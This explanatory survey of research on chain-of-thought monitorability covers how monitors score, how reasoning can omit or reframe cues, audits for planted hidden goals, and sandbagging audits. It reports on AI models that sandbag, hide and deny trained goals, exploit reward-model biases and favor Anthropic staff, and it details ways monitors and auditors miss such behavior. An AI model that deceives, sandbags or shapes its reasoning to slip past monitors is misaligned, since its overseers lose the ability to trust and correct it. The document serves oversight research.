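A monitor is a person or program that reads a model's reasoning and flags a specified problem, such as cheating. Monitorability is how well a monitor can do this. It is narrower than what NSG measures, because the monitor has to detect one problem instead of predicting the model's answers in general.

Guan and colleagues proposed a score for it in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). As in planted-hint tests, researchers add a cue to a question, such as a user's opinion, and see whether the model's answer changes. The difficulty is that a model may give the suggested answer when it would have done so anyway. The score therefore starts with the smallest share of suggested answers that the cue must have caused:

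R = [P(suggested answer with the cue) − P(suggested answer without it)] / P(suggested answer with the cue).

The monitor should flag at least this share, so

true-positive rate = min(1, share of suggested answers flagged / R).

A true-negative rate is the share of unaffected answers that the monitor correctly leaves alone. There are two of these, one for questions without the cue (TNR₀) and one for questions where the model saw the cue but answered differently (TNR₁). The whole score is

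monitorability = true-positive rate × √(TNR₀ × TNR₁).

Suppose a model gives the suggested answer 20% of the time without the cue and 80% with it. Then R is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. If the monitor flags 60% of the suggested answers, its true-positive rate is 0.60/0.75, or 0.8. With true-negative rates of 0.95 and 0.90, the score is about 0.74. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. But a monitor that flagged any 75% of the suggested answers would have a true-positive rate of 1, even if some of those answers had nothing to do with the cue.

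### When faithfulness and monitorability part ways

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured both properties on the same models in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to write shorter reasoning, using three training methods and several length limits, for a total of 15 combinations. NSG fell significantly in 11 of them.

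The main cause was that the models had become less consistent, which no explanation can make up for. One model originally based its diabetes diagnoses almost entirely on patients' glucose levels, as described in its reasoning. After training, its reasoning still listed glucose as the main factor, but the model diagnosed diabetes in about a quarter of its answers on patients with normal levels. Its NSG on these questions fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. Across the 15 combinations, changes in NSG correlated strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) and more weakly with changes in the length of the reasoning (0.46).

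Monitorability fell only slightly in most cases. When the cue was a user's political views or other preferences, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below the original, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. Even short reasoning has room to mention that the user leans left. On medical questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that most colleagues favor a certain answer, most models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. But under the tightest length limit, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2.

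One of those three models, Qwen3-8B, gives the clearest reason not to use NSG to judge whether a monitor would notice something. Its NSG under the tightest limit was 30.6%, about the same as before training (29.8%). But among the answers that followed the medical cue, the share in which the monitor judged that the reasoning ignored the cue rose from 6% to 40%. Another model kept mentioning the cue but increasingly presented it as agreeing with its own medical argument, which gives a monitor little reason to flag it. For example, it wrote, "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect."

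NSG also averages over cases that differ in how much they matter for detecting deception. In pairs of questions where the changed facts made the model change its answer, the original models' reasoning lowered the accuracy of other models' predictions by 2 to 3 points, although an ideal reader could have gained 6 to 10. In one pair, two patients differed only in their genetic risk of diabetes, and the model diagnosed only the one with higher risk. Its reasoning about the other patient had set genetic risk aside. All three readers that saw this reasoning predicted the wrong answer for the patient with higher risk, and all three that didn't see it were right. So explanations can raise accuracy overall while lowering it in the cases where a hidden influence changes the decision.

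These were all single answers, and the models had nothing to gain by hiding the cues. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also considered a test in which agents pursue a hidden task alongside their official one, but even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete the test's tasks reliably enough to be evaluated.

### When a task requires written reasoning

There is a good argument that reasoning text will expose some kinds of deception. If a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out the steps, the steps have to be in the text. For example, an agent that spreads a hidden payment over twenty invoices has to keep track of the amounts, and a monitor could read them in the text.

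*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on this idea. A language model rates each reasoning text from 0 to 4 on legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and on coverage, which is whether it contains all the steps that person would need to reach the same answer. The researchers used only difficult problems that the model being tested had solved, because a correct answer to a hard problem suggests that real reasoning took place.

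The five models, all from 2025, each scored at least 97% of the possible points for legibility and 95% for coverage. The ratings also dropped, as they should, when the researchers scrambled the texts or removed important steps.

A high coverage score shows that the text contains reasoning that leads to the answer. The rater never looks inside the model, so the score doesn't show that the model used that reasoning. Emmons and colleagues say that their scores measure how models reason by default and can't replace tests against models that deliberately evade monitors. Many deceptions also don't need much reasoning. For example, the factory agent can pick the wrong supplier and write down a false reason without working anything out.

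### When the evidence is there and the reader misses it

Even if the revealing fact is in the text, someone has to recognize it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where monitors had all the information they needed and still failed. Three models analyzed computer code for security flaws. In one of them, DeepSeek-14B, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity that tended to appear when the model's reasoning stated a flaw in the code. Suppressing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns. This is some evidence that the stated reasoning was connected to what drove the verdict, though it is far from proof that the reasoning was faithful.

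Three other language models then acted as a jury. They received the code, the reasoning, the verdict and a reference answer, and labeled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. For DeepSeek-14B, their labels matched a human's 42% of the time, while labeling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. Across all three models, the jury labeled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

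In one example, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory for it. The jury unanimously accepted this. But the functions that measure the text and copy it all stop at the same null character, so the flaw doesn't exist. A human expert who had the same information as the jury rejected the analysis. When the researchers told the jury to quote evidence from the code for each claim, it accepted almost nothing.

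People can be misled too. Readers of formal rules for robots tended to approve rules that allowed the robots to lose, and *From Plausible to Actionable* cites two studies in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

Li and colleagues also describe a case where the monitor succeeded but they could not show that the reasoning was faithful. DeepSeek-14B answered factual questions, and the prompt sometimes included a false claim that an expert favored a wrong option. A monitor correctly sorted all 22 test cases into answers the claim had changed and answers it hadn't. But seven attempts to find a specific place inside the model where the claim took effect all failed. The reasoning mentioned the claim in 73% of cases, but a mention may not describe the claim's effect accurately.

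The perfect score is also less impressive than it sounds, because a rule based only on the final answer would have got all 22 cases right. The monitor had the correct answers, and in this set the changed answers were exactly the wrong ones. In real use, a monitor that already had the correct answer would seldom need the reasoning.

Li and colleagues therefore want researchers to list every link that a claim about monitoring depends on and mark each one as supported, unsupported or assumed. The links run from the model's computation to its reasoning, from the reasoning to the answer, and from the reasoning and answer to the monitor's judgment. In the second case, the evidence supports using the monitor to flag similar answers, but it doesn't support presenting the reasoning as an account of how the model reached them.

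Li and colleagues argue that better monitors would not necessarily solve the problem, because they could detect more without making the reasoning any more faithful. Once monitors are better than people at a task, agreement with human labels can no longer show that the monitors are right. Researchers would need other evidence, such as running a supposed attack to see if it works.

### Searching for a planted goal

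The most direct test is an audit in which one group trains a model to have a hidden goal and another group tries to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a well-known example. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025), the audited model had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Three of the four human teams discovered the goal.

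AI systems can now do such searches too. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic reports that its agents found a planted goal. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, then tested which tools help. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests, and to deny it when asked. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

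| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied prompts that the model continues as plain text | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that make it write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied prompts that supply the first words of its answer | 51.6% |
| Records of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changes to its internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

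The two best techniques get the model to reveal its behavior in text other than its own answers. The third starts the model's answer for it, which can produce a reply it would otherwise avoid. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When it had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the favoritism this way in 14 of 16 attempts. The variety of the prompts, which another language model wrote, mattered as much as the technique. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, all three techniques did slightly worse than ordinary conversation.

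Tools that read or change a model's internal activity helped with some of the easier models, raising the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With models that had stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered the success rate by more than 3 points. Sometimes the investigator had good evidence and didn't use it. For example, it was examining a model that cheats on programming tests when one tool pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

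A tool can also help only if it adds information that the model's answers and explanations haven't already revealed. Zhong and colleagues proved that a tool can raise accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the additional information it provides about the model's answer, measured in nats. With 0.02 nats, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. In their experiment, the best tool, which estimates how much each fact contributes to the answer, raised accuracy from 75.0% to 78.7% when explanations were misleading. Most other tools reflected which facts were in the question rather than which ones decided the answer, and made almost no difference.

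Planted goals may be easier to find than natural ones. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. According to a summary of the paper, AI investigators with this tool were better at auditing a deliberately misaligned model than those without it. A model that Anthropic used for such an audit had dozens of odd habits, including putting chocolate into every recipe.

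Karvonen and colleagues found that the same tool and two others gave no benefit on natural behavior, which lacks the obvious traces that planted behavior leaves inside a model. They also reviewed four published cases in which the tool had suggested why a model behaved oddly. In each case, another language model could guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone.

Every model in *AuditBench* was hiding something, so the results don't show how often an investigator would accuse a harmless one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of them distracting habits such as using double negatives. Another team had 160 hours of working time to find the sandbaggers. It classified only one model correctly,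 missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models.

The investigators had relied heavily on reading the models' answers, and the distracting habits looked suspicious. Programs that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception correctly flagged one sandbagger but also raised false alarms. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly.

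Training was the most useful tool because a single correct example restored a sandbagger's full performance. But training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. These results come from only one team of investigators and a few models, so they can't provide reliable detection rates. The models had also learned to underperform without reasoning about it, so there was no written plan to find.

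### How many alarms would be real?

False alarms matter even more when deception is rare. Suppose 1 episode in 10,000 is deceptive, and a monitor flags 90% of deceptive episodes and 1% of honest ones. In a million episodes, it would flag 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9%, would be real.

In general, if p is the share of deceptive episodes, t the share of them that the monitor catches, and f the share of honest episodes it flags, then

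share of alarms that are real = pt / [pt + (1 − p)f].

For the same monitor, this share depends almost entirely on how common deception is:

| Deceptive episodes | Alarms that are real | False alarms for each real one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 111 |

The product of this monitor's true-positive and true-negative rates is 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.89, in every row. The monitorability score is a product of the same kind, so it can be high even when reviewers have to check more than a hundred honest episodes for each deceptive one. They might soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

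If 1 episode in 10,000 is deceptive, the monitor can flag only about 1 in 11,000 honest episodes if half its alarms are to be real. Small tests can't establish a rate nearly that low. The monitor that got all 22 cases right raised no false alarms in 11 unchanged cases, but that result is statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 24%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 11,000 would take about 33,000 honest episodes without a false alarm.

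A second check can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose another monitor with the same error rates examined only the flagged episodes, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's. About 45% of the remaining alarms would then be real, though the two monitors together would catch 81% of the deceptive episodes instead of 90%. But two monitors that read the same explanation will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second one should look at different evidence, such as the factory's invoices and delivery records.
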